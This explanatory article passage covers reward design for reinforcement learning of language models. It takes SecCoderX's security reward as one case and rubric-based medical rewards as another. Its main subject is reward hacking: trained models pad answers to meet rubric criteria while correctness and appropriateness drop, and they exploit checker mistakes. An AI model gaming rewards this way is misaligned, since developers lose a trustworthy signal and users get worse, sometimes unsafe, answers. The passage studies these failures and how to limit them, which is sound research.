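SecCoderX, the method in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, combines a sum with a product. It has no unit tests for its 24,000 training tasks, so it compares each program with the one the model wrote before training. The reward is

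format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity).

The format term is 1 if the code is wrapped in the required markers. The security term is 2 if a trained detector finds no vulnerability and 0 otherwise. The length term is 1 if the program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the original, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 otherwise. The similarity term measures how closely the structures of the two programs match, ignoring names, on a scale from 0 to 1.

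The length term discourages nearly empty programs. An empty program in the right format would earn 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3, assuming a similarity of zero. An insecure copy of the original earns 2, and a secure program of similar length with a similarity of 0.9 earns 7.8. The similarity term is meant to prevent fixes that change what the program does.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with each term removed in turn. In the table's combined score, a program gets credit for function only if it is also secure.

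| Reward | Secure | Function score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 47.6% | 57.3 | 32.5 |
| Full reward | 54.0% | 56.3 | 35.8 |
| Without security | 48.1% | 59.7 | 33.2 |
| Without length | 48.3% | 57.1 | 33.5 |
| Without similarity | 56.0% | 50.8 | 36.4 |
| Without format | 55.4% | 54.6 | 36.4 |

With the full reward, the model became more secure and lost only one point of function. Without the similarity term, it lost 6.5 points, so comparing structures seems to have limited displacement from security to function. Removing the length term reduced security and left function about the same, which is not what the term's purpose suggests. The researchers suggest that the term kept the model looking for small repairs instead of rewriting the program.

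The combined score was about half a point higher without the similarity or format term. These differences come from single results, so they don't show that the terms were harmful, but they also don't suggest that adding terms always helps.

### Rubrics with many criteria

For tasks with no single right answer, developers increasingly use rubrics, which list criteria such as "tells the user to call emergency services". An AI judge checks each criterion, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of the results. Mang and colleagues used rubrics to reduce unsupported steps in mathematics, but a rubric can leave out important kinds of error.

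In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on a rubric made qualities outside it worse. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions, using rubrics with about 26 criteria each. Three leading AI models then rated the answers on a seven-point scale without seeing the rubrics. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. The same judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

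The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to including particular content and only 8.6% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. A model could therefore score higher by adding material, even if some of it was wrong. The answers became longer and contained more incorrect claims, but also more claims overall. The lower ratings show that quality suffered, but without an error rate per claim, we can't tell how much of the decline in factual correctness was displacement.

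*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested whether summing the scores on medical criteria was part of the problem. It kept the criteria the same and changed only how they were combined. The paper measured appropriateness with separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. "Coverage" is the score on the kind of detailed rubric that training rewarded.

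| Reward for Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shortening answers by 42% recovered almost none, so length alone didn't cause the loss. The last version in the table also withholds a group's credit if the answer contains a listed failure, such as delaying urgent care. But it still adds the groups' scores together, so a gain in one group can offset a loss in another, and appropriateness stayed well below its starting level.

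The researchers could see the problem in the reward before training. They edited the untrained model's answers, as in the planted-error test, and found that naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as an ordinary paraphrase changed it. With rewritten groups, naming an item raised the reward by 2.2 points and deleting the advice lowered it by 2.2.

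Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, randomly left out 30% to 50% of a rubric's criteria at each training step so that a model couldn't rely on the same easy points every time. With the full rubric, a stronger judge's score for an 8B model's science answers peaked at 67.5% and averaged 50.4% late in training. Leaving out about half of the criteria at each step raised the late average to 57.4%. Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and it adds no penalty for errors that the full rubric omits.

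### Adding one broad judgement

A team can also add a general quality score, which could penalize errors that no narrow check covers. For example, Chen and colleagues' relevance reward discouraged padding, and ESREAL's whole-image reward discouraged nearly empty captions.

However, a broad judgement gives a vaguer signal. In the study by Wu and colleagues, a reward model trained on overall preferences agreed with people on only 57.2% of pairs of responses, compared with 70.9% for a model that judged only completeness. Training on overall preferences reduced factual errors but made irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text more common.

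Broad judges have biases too, such as the preference for confident answers that Lamparth and colleagues suspected in their reward model. They can also disagree strongly with each other. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two AI judges without a rubric compared science answers from the untrained model with answers from a model trained on the weighted sum. One judge chose the untrained model's answer in 1.2% of pairs, and the other chose it in 90.3%. Training on one judge's verdicts would push the model in a very different direction from training on the other's.

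Using a broad judgement as a constraint, requiring that quality doesn't fall, therefore seems safer than letting it dominate a sum. The model would gain less reward from exploiting the judge's biases, although none of these studies tested this approach. The team would still need a different judge for evaluation.

### More checks, more mistakes

Each added check can also be wrong. On average across four test sets, the vulnerability detector in SecCoderX missed 19% of vulnerable programs, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. False alarms accumulate when an output must pass every check. If ten independent checkers each wrongly reject 5% of good outputs, only about 60% of good outputs pass all ten.

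A sum avoids that problem, but equal weights don't give checks equal influence. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that an AI judge's scores separate good and bad responses much more widely on some criteria than on others. If meeting one criterion raises its score by 30 points and meeting another by 10, the first counts three times as much in the sum. Rescaling the scores to make the gaps equal lowered the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because it magnified the noise in scores with narrower gaps.

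Training can also make a checker's mistakes more common. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that a model newly satisfied according to GPT-4o-mini, the weaker of their two checkers. On medical questions, the three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of these new successes early in training and 65% later. With the stronger checker, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

Even perfect checkers can't penalize errors that aren't on their list. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises its criteria during training in response to the model's own errors, so it can start penalizing a new kind of error partway through the run. But it can only do so after a person or another model has identified that error.
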